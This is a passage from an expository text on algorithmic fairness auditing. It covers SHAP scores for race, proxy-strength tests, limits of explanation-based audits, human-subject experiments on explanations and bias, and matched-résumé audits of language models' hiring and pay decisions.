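The two insurance models from the section on counterfactual fairness are a good test because we know which one is fair. Race $A$ is 0 or 1 with an average of 0.5, and the preference for red $X$ also averages 0.5. The model that leaves out race, $1.6X - 0.8$, is unfair, while the model that uses race, $2X - 2A$, is fair.

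In the unfair model, the weight on race is zero, so every driver's race score is 0. In the fair model, the race score is $-2(A - 0.5)$, which is +1 for every driver in group 0 and −1 for every driver in group 1. An auditor who treated a nonzero race score as proof of discrimination, and a zero score as proof of its absence, would misjudge both models.

Comparing all the scores between groups is more informative. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) discusses splitting a measure of unfairness among a model's inputs. In the unfair model, the preference for red has an average score of +0.8 in group 1 and −0.8 in group 0, which accounts for the whole gap of 1.6 between the groups' predictions. In the fair model, its average scores are +1 and −1, but the race scores cancel them. The split shows which input a gap comes from, although the auditor could find the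 gap itself without feature scores.

### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Varying features independently can produce impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Some versions of SHAP avoid this by accounting for correlations between features. Once a person's race is included, for example, these versions fill in the missing features with values typical of people of that race. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP this way and treated independent variation as an approximation.

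These versions can give race a nonzero score even when the model does not use it. For a driver in group 1 under the unfair model, revealing race first raises the expected preference for red from 0.5 to 1, which raises the expected prediction from 0 to 0.8. If we reveal the preference for red first, revealing race afterward does not change the prediction. The driver's race score is the average of 0.8 and 0, or +0.4.

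| How SHAP fills in missing features | Race scores in the unfair model, $1.6X - 0.8$ | Race scores in the fair model, $2X - 2A$ |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 in both groups | +1 in group 0, −1 in group 1 |
| Respecting correlations | −0.4 in group 0, +0.4 in group 1 | On average, about +0.4 in group 0 and −0.4 in group 1 |

The bottom right entry assumes that aggressiveness follows a normal distribution. Scores that respect correlations between features reveal the influence of race on the unfair model, but race gets scores that are just as large on average in the fair model. The scores differ only in their signs, and interpreting the signs requires knowing why group 1 prefers red.

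In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the same effect in an American health survey of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but SHAP still assigned it credit when the calculation accounted for correlations between features. They suggest this could reveal a model's hidden dependence on a sensitive feature its builders left out, but note that an ordinary correlation analysis could do so too.

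Feature scores computed by varying features independently are more useful to a rejected applicant who wants a different decision. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict loan defaults using data from the lending site LendingClub, then set each applicant's highest-scoring features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much more when the scores came from varying features independently, because changing a feature that the model ignores doesn't change its prediction.

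Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), some recommend varying features independently for almost every purpose, while others object that this tests the model on descriptions of implausible people. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) connects the dispute to detecting redlining.

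When SHAP varies each feature independently, a linear model's race score shows whether the model takes race as an input. A model with a score of zero may still use proxies. When SHAP accounts for correlations between features, a nonzero race score may mean that the model uses race or only that its other inputs are correlated with race. In both cases, deciding whether the model is unfair requires a further argument, like the one about why some drivers prefer red.

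A large race score does not mean that race changed the decision. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) treated Adult census records as job applications and a high income as selection. The audit looked for decisions that would change if a candidate had the race, sex and age group of the most favoured candidates. Protected features' share of the total feature scores was worse than guessing at identifying these decisions, with an AUC of 0.265. A large race score may not change the outcome for a candidate far below the cut-off, but a tiny one can when the candidate is close to it.

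Rerunning the model with the protected features replaced gave an AUC of 0.963, but the comparison favors this test because Barach used the same replacement to define which decisions were affected. Like the race score, the test would flag only the fair red car model, and it misses any proxy the auditor has not listed. Correcting the flagged decisions made selection rates more equal, but they still fell short of the legal threshold because permitted features such as education and working hours also carried information about the protected characteristics.

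### Measuring the strength of a proxy

Common measures of association, such as correlation, average over everyone, so they can miss a feature that reveals race clearly for a few people and not at all for the rest.

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test for whether a feature is a proxy for membership in a given group. The test divides a numerical feature into ranges, such as ten with equal numbers of people, and calculates the share of people in each range who belong to the group. The feature counts as a proxy if the largest share reaches a threshold.

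The threshold depends on the size of the group. If it were 95% for everyone, a group that makes up half the population would reach it when a value was 19 times as common among its members as among other people. For a group that makes up 3% of the population, the value would have to be 614 times as common. Sharma therefore fixes this ratio, known as the Bayes factor $B$, and calculates the threshold $T$ from the group's share of the population, $\pi$:

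$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

With $B = 19$, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population and 37% for one that makes up 3%.

Sharma simulated a feature with a proxy of strength exactly 19 hidden in one tenth of its range. The feature's correlation with group membership was only 0.02, but the test estimated that 78% of the people in the most revealing range belonged to the group. The true share was 83%. Because the test's estimate was slightly low, it would tend to miss a proxy right at the threshold.

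On the Adult records, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for men, and "wife" and domestic work in private households as proxies for women. It also flagged individual countries of origin. For example, 95% of people from the Philippines were in the category for Asians and Pacific Islanders. Mutual information, another common measure of association, instead ranked the United States highest for association with this category, because only 1% of people from the United States were in it.

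Sharma treats that ranking as a defect of mutual information, but the ranking is relevant to discrimination. An employer that favoured candidates from the United States would disadvantage Asian candidates, yet Sharma's test does not flag "United States" as a proxy for any racial group. White people made up 86% of the records, and the test would flag the value as a proxy for them only if 99% of people from the United States were white, whereas 88% were.

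The test also examines one feature at a time. Sharma acknowledges that several features can each pass it and still reveal group membership when combined, as in the first section's calculation with hundreds of weak features.

### When a proxy is also a legitimate predictor

American lenders generally accept credit scores as a fair input, although the scores differ between racial groups. A US Federal Reserve definition, discussed by Sharma, is meant to distinguish such features from proxies. Under this definition, a feature is a proxy only if it predicts repayment purely through its association with a group. A feature that still predicts repayment among people of the same group is not a proxy.

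The preference for red cars is not a proxy by this definition, because it predicts accidents within each race. Yet the model without race still rates group 1 as riskier for no good reason. The result of Sharma's test depends on the chosen strength $B$. If aggressiveness is normally distributed, group 1 makes up 87% of the 10% of drivers who like red most, which is a Bayes factor of 6.6. The feature would pass with $B = 19$ and fail with $B = 3$, and Sharma uses both values in different experiments.

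The preference for red contains information about both aggression and race, so it is a legitimate predictor and also a proxy for race. Removing it would discard the information about aggression.

Sharma's compromise is to keep the feature but add a correction to each person's value, calculated from that person's other features, so that the most revealing values reveal less about group membership. Sharma tested this on 2018 California census data, in a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Low schooling was a proxy for the census category "some other race", which made up 12% of the population but at least 29% of people without a high school diploma. Removing schooling lowered the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. Three corrected versions avoided 51% to 89% of this loss, while the largest share of group members in any range of values fell to between 14% and 24%.

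The experiment used $B = 3$. With $B = 19$, the threshold would have been 72% and schooling would not have counted as a proxy. Sharma measured accuracy and how revealing the feature was, but not whether the corrected model treated the groups more equally. The law is unsettled on whether a lender may use data on race to design such corrections. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

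### Finding a proxy in a single decision

Someone contesting a refusal needs to know whether a proxy affected their own case. In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) use logic rather than scores to address this. They explain a decision with a set of facts about the person that guarantees it whatever the person's other characteristics, with no unnecessary facts included. Such an explanation involves proxy discrimination if it omits the protected characteristic but fits only people from one group.

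In one example, a small neural network classifies a man named Yahya as a good credit risk. The network was trained on the German Credit dataset, with every feature reduced to yes or no. The explanation for the decision is that he is older than the median applicant, his savings are not in the most common category, his last loan was short, he wants to buy a car and he is single. It does not mention sex, but the data contain no single women who want to buy a car, so the explanation fits only men. Being single and wanting to buy a car can together reveal a person's sex even if neither does alone.

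Sonna and Grastien then test whether Yahya's treatment was fair. They assume that the signs of creditworthiness can differ between men and women, and look for an equivalent explanation for a woman. They keep the facts about age, savings and the last loan, and change those they regard as tied to sex. The network also rates a woman as a good risk if she is not single but otherwise matches this description. They conclude that the decision was biased yet fair, and that fairness sometimes requires a model to use a protected characteristic or a proxy for it. The red car model with race supports the same conclusion.

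The example shows that the method can work, but Sonna and Grastien did not test it on a large scale, so it doesn't show that the method works reliably. Their definition counts a decision as biased only if every possible explanation of it is biased, and they present only one explanation of the decision about Yahya. Their dataset contains no single women buying cars, but such a woman could apply in the future. The verdict of fairness also depends on which facts the analyst treats as equivalent for men and women, a choice much like that of a similarity metric.

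### Whether outside explanations can certify fairness

Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that no explanation fitted from outside a model can prove that there is no unfairness. Their standard is that people who are alike in every relevant respect should get the same kinds of explanations, whatever their group.

An outside method uses only a model's outputs on a limited number of inputs. A fair model and an unfair one could give the same outputs on all of those inputs and differ elsewhere, and the method would then explain both in the same way. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that passing such an audit never proves a model is fair, and that better algorithms cannot change this. Developers can also deliberately manipulate the explanations of an unfair model so that it appears fair.

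The argument works only if the unfairness lies among inputs that the auditor did not try, so its conclusion is too broad. If a model uses only two racial groups and a whole-number credit score from 300 to 850, it has 1,102 possible inputs, and an auditor can try them all. Trying every input becomes impossible with many features, but the auditor can still use a random sample to put an upper limit on how common a problem is. If changing the recorded race makes no difference for 300 applicants chosen at random, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would make a difference for no more than about 1% of applicants.

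Similarly, *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) calculates a range for a measure of a language model's unfairness using only the scores the model returns. These guarantees cover specific, limited properties and don't require explaining the model.

A more serious weakness of feature scores is that they may not show how a prediction would change if one feature changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that SHAP can be no better than guessing at this for moderately complex models, such as neural networks, though not for linear models.

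For example, suppose that a lender's model takes 10 points from low earners in group 1 and gives everyone else in that group 15 extra points, compared with similar people in group 0. The two groups are the same size and a fifth of each are low earners, so belonging to group 1 is worth 10 points on average. SHAP considers two orders for a low earner in group 1:

- If we reveal race first, her expected score rises by 5 points, because before that she was equally likely to belong to either group.
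- If we reveal race after income, her expected score falls by 5 points for the same reason.

The average is a race score of 0, although she would have 10 more points in the other group.

Running the model once with each race would reveal those 10 points. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend direct tests of this kind, in which the auditor decides on the exact question and then runs the model as many times as needed to answer it. Both SHAP and the direct test work from outside the model, so the problem here is how SHAP summarises the model's outputs, not the auditor's lack of access.

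A guarantee based on feature scores can also be about the wrong property. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* derives guarantees for auditors from Shapley values and measures whether features contribute unequally to predictions. The fair insurance model would score badly on such a measure because both of its features contribute unequally, even though the inequalities cancel out.

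Correlated features can also make rankings of feature importance unstable. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that if two features are correlated and equally useful, retraining a model with different random numbers reverses their ranking half of the time. One auditor might conclude that a lender's model relies mainly on postcodes, and another, after retraining, that it relies mainly on income. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting correlated, equally useful features as tied.

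They compare an audit for proxies under these conditions to a coin flip. The comparison holds for conclusions about the lender's data and training method, but less so for conclusions about one finished model. The two models may differ in how much they rely on postcodes, and an applicant has a complaint about the model that refused her, even if retraining would have produced a better one.

Popoola and Sheppard expect stronger guarantees from auditors who can inspect a model's parameters and training data, but accept that these auditors still need causal assumptions. For instance, an auditor cannot tell from the formula alone whether the insurance model $2X - 2A$ is counterfactually fair, because that depends on facts about the drivers that the formula does not contain.

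## Experiments on whether explanations help people find bias

Heatmaps and feature scores reveal discrimination only if people interpret them correctly. Researchers have tested whether people do by giving them explanations of models with known faults. The experiments measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people can tell a biased model from an unbiased one, whether they call a model unfair when asked, rightly or wrongly, and whether their own decisions about loans or jobs treat groups more equally. An explanation can change any one of these without changing the others.

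### Models with a planted fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers with faults they had planted. One task was to sort children into five age groups from hand X-rays. The researchers added a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and the networks learned to treat the addition as a sign of that age group. The researchers planted similar faults in classifiers for knee X-rays and dog breeds.

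To check that a model relied on the tag, they added it to images that the model had placed in other groups. If more than 85% of these images moved to the group associated with the tag, the model counted as faulty. A model counted as normal if fewer than 10% moved for each of the three additions.

The researchers then compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They made three comparisons:

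- **Known fault:** the faulty model's heatmaps for tagged images, against an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag. A high score means that the heatmaps find the tag.
- **Unknown fault:** the faulty model's heatmaps for untagged images, against a normal model's heatmaps for the same images. An engineer who has never thought of the tag would see only such images. A high score means that nothing looks wrong.
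- **False alarm:** the faulty model's heatmaps for tagged images, against a normal model's. A high score means that the normal model appears to rely on a tag that it ignores.

The table gives the range of scores for four heatmap methods on the hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Known fault (higher is better) | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.13 to 0.21 |
| Unknown fault (lower is better) | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
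| False alarm (lower is better) | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.51 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when it was in the image but largely missed the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not rely on it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model uses it. For tagged images, the normal models' heatmaps scored between 0.46 and 0.61 when compared with the ideal heatmap for a faulty model.

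Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps do not reveal a fault that nobody suspects. Their scores for the tag are less clear-cut. Three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which counts as weak similarity under the paper's rule of thumb, so the faulty model's heatmaps did look different from the normal model's. But an engineer usually has only one model and would not know that its heatmaps should look different.

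The researchers also tested concept scores, using the TCAV method described earlier. The scores detected the tag and the stripes when they tested for them by name, but not the blur. Scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, did not differ significantly between faulty and normal models. However, concept scores produced fewer false alarms than heatmaps.

A third method ranks the training images by how much they influenced the model's answer for a new image. One way to check the ranking is to count how many of the top-ranked images belong to the same class as the new one. Faulty models scored better on this check, so it could make an engineer more confident in a faulty model.

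### What people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to assess a classifier of dog breeds. About half of them had trained a machine learning model. They saw the classifier's predictions with heatmaps, concept scores, influential training images or no explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for use. The researchers told a randomly chosen group what kinds of fault to look for. The table shows the median ratings.

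| Explanation | Not told, normal model | Not told, faulty model | Told, normal model | Told, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People who did not know what to look for rated the faulty model 3 when they saw any of the explanations and 4 when they saw none. The explanations made them more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. Among people who knew what to look for, only those who saw concept scores rejected it, giving it a median rating of 2.

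The ratings of the normal model complicate this result. Among people who knew what to look for, the median rating was one point lower for the faulty model than for the normal one, whether they saw heatmaps or concept scores. Those who saw concept scores rated both models lower than those who saw heatmaps. Those who saw training images gave every model a 3, so they were cautious but could not tell the models apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to support many further conclusions.

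Someone investigating discrimination falls between the two groups. She knows from the law to look for race and sex, but she doesn't know which proxies a model might use. Some proxies, such as the signs of race in chest X-rays, are hard to see, which makes them more like the blur than the tag.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, partly disagree with Adebayo and colleagues. They replaced the human reader with a second classifier, which predicted from an explanation whether it came from a faulty model. For each planted fault, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30. Its accuracy ranged from 71% to 89%, depending on the fault and the type of explanation, compared with 50% for random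 guessing.

The explanations therefore contained information about the faults, though often in a form that people cannot see. When the explanations were influential training images, the classifier was usually right even for pictures that lacked the planted signal and came from a class unconnected to it. However, it had learned from dozens of models with the same fault it had to detect. An auditor who suspects a particular proxy could perhaps train such a detector, but the experiment does not show that the detector could find a fault nobody had thought of.

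### Loans, gender and women's colleges

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) asked 350 participants to predict, with advice from an AI model, whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The loan records were real, but the researchers assigned each applicant a gender so that women repaid late more often than men. Some participants saw the applicant's gender. Others saw a university instead, which could serve as a proxy for gender because some were women's colleges.

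Each participant judged ten applicants, five women and five men. The AI predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay. About 60% of the participants also saw an explanation, a bar chart showing how much each fact about the applicant had pushed the prediction towards repayment or lateness.

All participants then learned that the AI had approved women at about two-thirds the rate of men, which violates the four-fifths rule. Some participants who saw universities also got a chart showing which universities had mostly female students. The others got only a general warning that a model can discriminate through proxies. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

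Participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the AI was fair to both genders. The researchers measured the fairness of participants' own decisions by dividing each person's approval rate for women by their approval rate for men. The table shows how both measures changed. Results in brackets are not statistically significant. The disclosures in the university columns include the chart of colleges.

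| Comparison | Gender shown: rating of AI's fairness | Gender shown: approval ratio | University shown: rating of AI's fairness | University shown: approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, against none | −0.89 | −0.13 | (+0.11) | −0.10 |
| After disclosures, without explanations | (−0.29) | (+0.09) | −0.42 | (+0.06) |
| After disclosures, with explanations | (−0.01) | (+0.09) | −0.66 | +0.16 |
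| Explanations and disclosures, against neither | −1.01 | (+0.01) | −0.46 | (+0.03) |

Participants rated the AI as much less fair when the chart showed a bar for gender, but not when it showed a bar for the university, although the AI was biased in both cases. This is a serious problem for using explanations as a safeguard, because if a lender leaves gender out of its model, the explanations will show people only proxies for gender, such as university.

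More surprisingly, explanations made people's own decisions less fair. Participants given explanations approved women 13 percentage points less often when they saw gender and 7 points less often when they saw universities. Their approval of men did not change significantly. So even participants who recognised the bias followed it more closely.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people to rationalise a biased prediction. The participants' written comments about universities support this. People relied on their own opinions of a college when they had no explanations, but tended to adopt the AI's when they had them. One participant who had explanations wrote that a women's college graduate "didn't go to a good college". Many participants, however, wrote that they were trying to ignore gender.

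The scoring may exaggerate the effect. A participant who answered "neutral" counted as agreeing with the AI, and some people who recognised the bias chose that answer. Explanations also raised accuracy, by 4 points with gender and 2 with universities. This is weak evidence in their favour, because the researchers had built the data so that women repaid less often, and a participant could become more accurate by treating women worse.

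Telling people which colleges were mostly female did help. Among participants with explanations, those who got only the general warning about proxies raised their approval ratio by 0.10, and those who also got the chart of colleges raised it by 0.16. The share of people who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the AI also rose by 22 percentage points with the chart, while the rise of 3 points without it was not significant.

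However, these gains mostly made up for the harm the explanations had done. As the last row of the table shows, participants who had both explanations and disclosures were much more likely to consider the AI unfair than those who had neither, but their decisions were no fairer. In every condition, participants decided more fairly than the AI would have on its own.

Every participant worked with a biased AI, so the study cannot show whether people would have distinguished it from a fair one. People might well judge the fair model in the red car example to be biased too, since its chart would also have a bar for race.

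Goyal and colleagues also describe two related experiments. In a 2023 study of bids for rental housing, explanations led people to make less fair decisions, even after they had lost access to the AI. In a 2019 experiment by Dodge and colleagues, explanations of individual cases, such as those showing the outcomes of similar people, helped participants see unfair differences between cases. Explanations of each feature's influence made participants more confident that they understood the model and more inclined to consider it fair. Fairness through awareness also requires comparing similar people, so the more useful explanation may have been the one closest to a direct test of fairness.

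### Two explanations for the same recommendations

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) separated people's opinion of a model from the decisions it makes. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and say whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Recruiters use software for similar tasks when they look for candidates online.

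An AI recommended an answer for each biography and was right about eight. Its six errors all followed stereotypes, since it mistook three female professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors. A third of the participants saw no explanation, a third saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten", and a third saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband" or "she". The highlights came from two real models with different vocabularies, and the researchers picked biographies on which both models gave the same answer.

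Participants who saw gendered words rated the AI's fairness 2.5 out of 5 on average, and those who saw job-related words rated it 3.5. Both groups saw the same recommendations, so any outcome gap was also the same. Participants were judging the apparent reasons for the recommendations, and those who saw job-related words largely didn't suspect the AI of bias, although it made the same stereotyped mistakes.

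Participants who rated the AI as least fair overruled 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who rated it as most fair. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary by Gallaga, reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI when its explanations showed gendered words rather than job-related ones. But they were no better at choosing which recommendations to overrule. Participants were right 59% of the time without explanations, 57% with job-related words and 58% with gendered words, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

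Even so, explanations that showed gendered words made the error rates for women and men more equal. Without explanations, participants mistook 41% of the female professors for teachers and 22% of the male ones, a gap of 19 points. The gap fell to about 10 points when explanations showed gendered words, but grew when they showed job-related words.

A gap can shrink in this way without anyone getting better at the task. Suppose the AI labels 100 women as teachers, and 50 of them are really professors. Someone who suspects sexism and overrules 40 of these labels at random will correct about 20 mistakes and make about 20 new ones. Her accuracy stays at about 50%, but about 20 fewer female professors are labeled as teachers.

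Whether that counts as an improvement depends on the purpose. It helps the professors who would otherwise have missed job advertisements, but it doesn't help a particular woman show that the AI was wrong about her. The benefit also depends on the AI being biased in the direction people expect. If the AI used gender to correct an error, people who overruled it for the same reason would bring the error back.

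The experiment showed each participant only one kind of highlighted word throughout. A real model would probably highlight a mixture, and people might then react less strongly. The participants were also members of the public rather than recruiters.

### The general claim that explanations improve fairness

Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, reviewed 175 articles and sorted their claims about explanations and fairness into seven kinds. Some articles claim that explanations help people detect bias, trace its source or remove it. Others claim that explanations help people judge a system, make people feel that the system is fair, or let them build their own idea of fairness into it. The vaguest claim is that explanations lead to fairness, and some articles treat explanations as either necessary or sufficient for it.

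An auditor can measure an outcome gap without any explanation, and a completely transparent rule can still be unfair. Deck and colleagues found that many articles treat any use of a protected characteristic as unfair without saying why. They conclude that the literature is too optimistic about explanations, which are one tool among many.

Three of the survey's four authors also ran the experiment with professors and teachers, so the survey and that experiment are not independent. The loan experiment came after the survey's search ended in September 2022. It was run by a different research group and supports the survey's scepticism.

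Some evidence suggests that explanations make people feel a system is fair, but that is a strange goal. In one study that the survey describes, people's ratings depended mainly on whether the decision had gone in their favour. In another, explanations made people rate a system as fairer even though the researchers had presented it as unfair. Deck and colleagues argue that explanations should instead help people form accurate opinions, so that they consider a system fair only if it is.

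Companies may not share that aim. The survey cites a 2022 experiment on how well different explanations expose unfair treatment. It found that a provider who wants to avoid complaints has an incentive to pick the least revealing explanation. The professor experiment suggests this could be easy, since changing the highlighted words raised the AI's fairness rating by one point even though its recommendations stayed the same.

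## Matched applications, edited images and the reasons models state

An auditor can change a sign of race or sex in an application and check whether the decision changes, without interpreting any explanations. Economists used this method on human employers long before anyone tried it on language models.

In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Some applicants had names typical of white Americans, such as Emily or Greg, and others had names typical of Black Americans, such as Lakisha or Jamal. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that employers called back about 9.7% of the applicants with white names and 6.5% of those with Black names. In 2022, other economists found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in a much larger experiment covering 108 big American companies.

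An auditor can submit the same résumé to a language model under two names and compare the answers. An employer would notice the duplicate, but a model usually handles each request separately. Gao and colleagues used this method to test 14 models. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real job postings and answered yes or no to a telephone interview. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but different names.

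Only the pairs that receive different answers contribute to the gap. If the model accepts only the white candidate in $b$ pairs and only the Black candidate in $c$ pairs, out of $n$ pairs in all, then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

For GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, $b$ was 953 and $c$ was 443, which gives a gap of 2.1 points in favour of white candidates. If names made no difference, $b$ and $c$ should be about equal. McNemar's test checks this by calculating

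$$\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{509^2}{1396} \approx 186$$

A value above 3.84 would be significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation here.

### What a matched pair leaves out

Comparing two matched applications that differ only in a signal of race or sex measures the effect of that signal. Two applicants with identical qualifications are at a distance of zero under most reasonable similarity metrics, so a consistent difference in their chances would usually violate fairness through awareness.

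The test does not measure effects that run through schooling, income or address, which would count under counterfactual fairness. The lender that approves people by postcode would therefore pass the test.

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) try to measure these indirect effects too. They use American population statistics to generate 60,884 résumés for five occupations, so that education, experience, names and home states vary with race and sex roughly as they do among real workers. They separate the effect that runs through education and experience, which an employer might be able to justify, from the effect that runs through names and addresses.

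Suppose a model gives these average scores:

| | Names and addresses typical of women | Names and addresses typical of men |
|---|---|---|
| **Qualifications typical of women** | 70 | 67 |
| **Qualifications typical of men** | 73 | 71 |

Switching to men's names and addresses lowers the score by 3 points with women's qualifications and by 2 points with men's. Yu and colleagues average the two changes to get an effect of −2.5, much as SHAP averages over the order of features. The same method gives an effect of +3.5 for qualifications. In an output audit, men would score 1 point higher overall, even though their names and addresses lower their scores.

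Yu and colleagues examined 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected characteristic. Both routes had significant effects in 53 of them. They also report a direct effect of race or sex, through neither route, in 49 of the 80 combinations in which the résumé did not openly reveal the characteristic. This is odd, because a model that sees only a résumé can learn the applicant's sex only from what the résumé contains, such as the name. The analysis merged rare categories into broader ones, so some of the direct effect may be an effect of names.

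A first name can suggest income, education or citizenship as well as race, so an experiment with only a few names might measure prejudice about class. Researchers reduce this problem by using many names for each group, but they cannot remove it if a group's typical names also tend to suggest a lower income.

### Hiring tests on language models

Karvonen and Marks tested seven models in 2025 on about 110 real IT résumés, changing only the names and pronouns. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate, in one of four wordings. The realistic version also said the job was at Meta and included a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table shows how much more often the models chose Black candidates than white ones, and women than men, in percentage points averaged over the four wordings.

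| Model | Black candidates' lead, simple prompt | Black candidates' lead, company details added | Women's lead, simple prompt | Women's lead, company details added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2 | 12 | 0 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −1 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

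An auditor who used only the simple prompt would have cleared nearly every model of racial bias. When the prompt included company details and one of the four wordings, Mistral Small accepted 51% of the Black candidates and 36% of the white ones.

Small changes to the task also affected the racial gap. When GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to write a short explanation before deciding, the gap was 0–4 points. It rose to 5–8 points when the prompt added that only the top 10% of candidates would get an interview.

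The models still favoured Black and female candidates, by similar margins, after Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages praising varied backgrounds from Meta's description of itself. Those passages might have encouraged the preference. The models also favoured the same groups when the employer was General Motors or Palantir.

In a test where an alumni network was the only hint of race, four models favoured alumni of Howard University and Morehouse College, two historically Black institutions, over alumni of Georgetown and Emory. The average lead was between 2 and 8 points.

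Tests of later models mostly find smaller gaps in the same direction. Gao and colleagues tested models released up to April 2026. Of the 13 released since the start of 2024, nine significantly favoured Black candidates, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and none significantly favoured white candidates. Most also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between model generations, but GPT-3.5 is their only example of the older generation. They also used a short prompt that did not describe the company's culture or include a selectivity rule, and such prompts hid most of the bias in the 2025 tests.

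In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 18 models to rate applicants for loans, jobs and flats from 0 to 100. The prompts stated each applicant's race and sex outright. Black applicants scored 0.9 to 1.6 points higher than white ones on average, and women scored 0.4 to 0.7 points higher than men. Claude Sonnet 5, however, rated Black loan applicants lower than white ones. The ratings do not show how many decisions would change. The average job applicant scored about 95, so a difference of 1 point would matter only if an employer set a very high cut-off or ranked candidates.

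Results also vary by model. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found significant differences between groups of names in Nemotron, but none in Minimax, DeepSeek or GPT-OSS. For the same surgeon's résumé, Nemotron's median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

### Better chances and lower pay

The direction of the bias can depend on the question. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked models whether they would hire a candidate and, separately, what they would pay. The models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most offered women less. Averaged over all industries, the pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar. The research began as a 2024 thesis and used models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, so it is weak evidence about the systems employers can buy now.

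Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, also found a pay gap in favour of men. They made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five fairly old models to estimate salaries, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. With each model in both roles, the male versions received higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

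However, these pairs differed in more than sex. A male version might describe the candidate as "decisive" and a technical lead, and the female version as "empathetic" and a people manager. Keita and colleagues separated the two influences by combining each kind of name with each kind of wording in 300 résumés. Masculine wording raised the estimates in all eight cases they tested, but a man's name, title and pronouns raised them significantly in only four, where they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

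The wording could still lead to discrimination by acting as a proxy for sex if real men and women describe themselves differently. But a model that assigns higher pay to a technical lead than to a people manager may be responding to the job rather than the person. The combined gap of 1.0% to 2.8% therefore cannot be used to estimate how much a model penalises women for their sex.

People can also reveal their identity through the way they write. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) found that models answering users' questions recommended lower salaries for non-white job applicants than for white ones, and higher salaries for women than for men. These results suggest that newer models do not always favour Black candidates for jobs or underpay women. An employer that wants to know whether its own system discriminates therefore has to test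 the model, prompt and decision it actually uses.

### Faces that differ in one attribute

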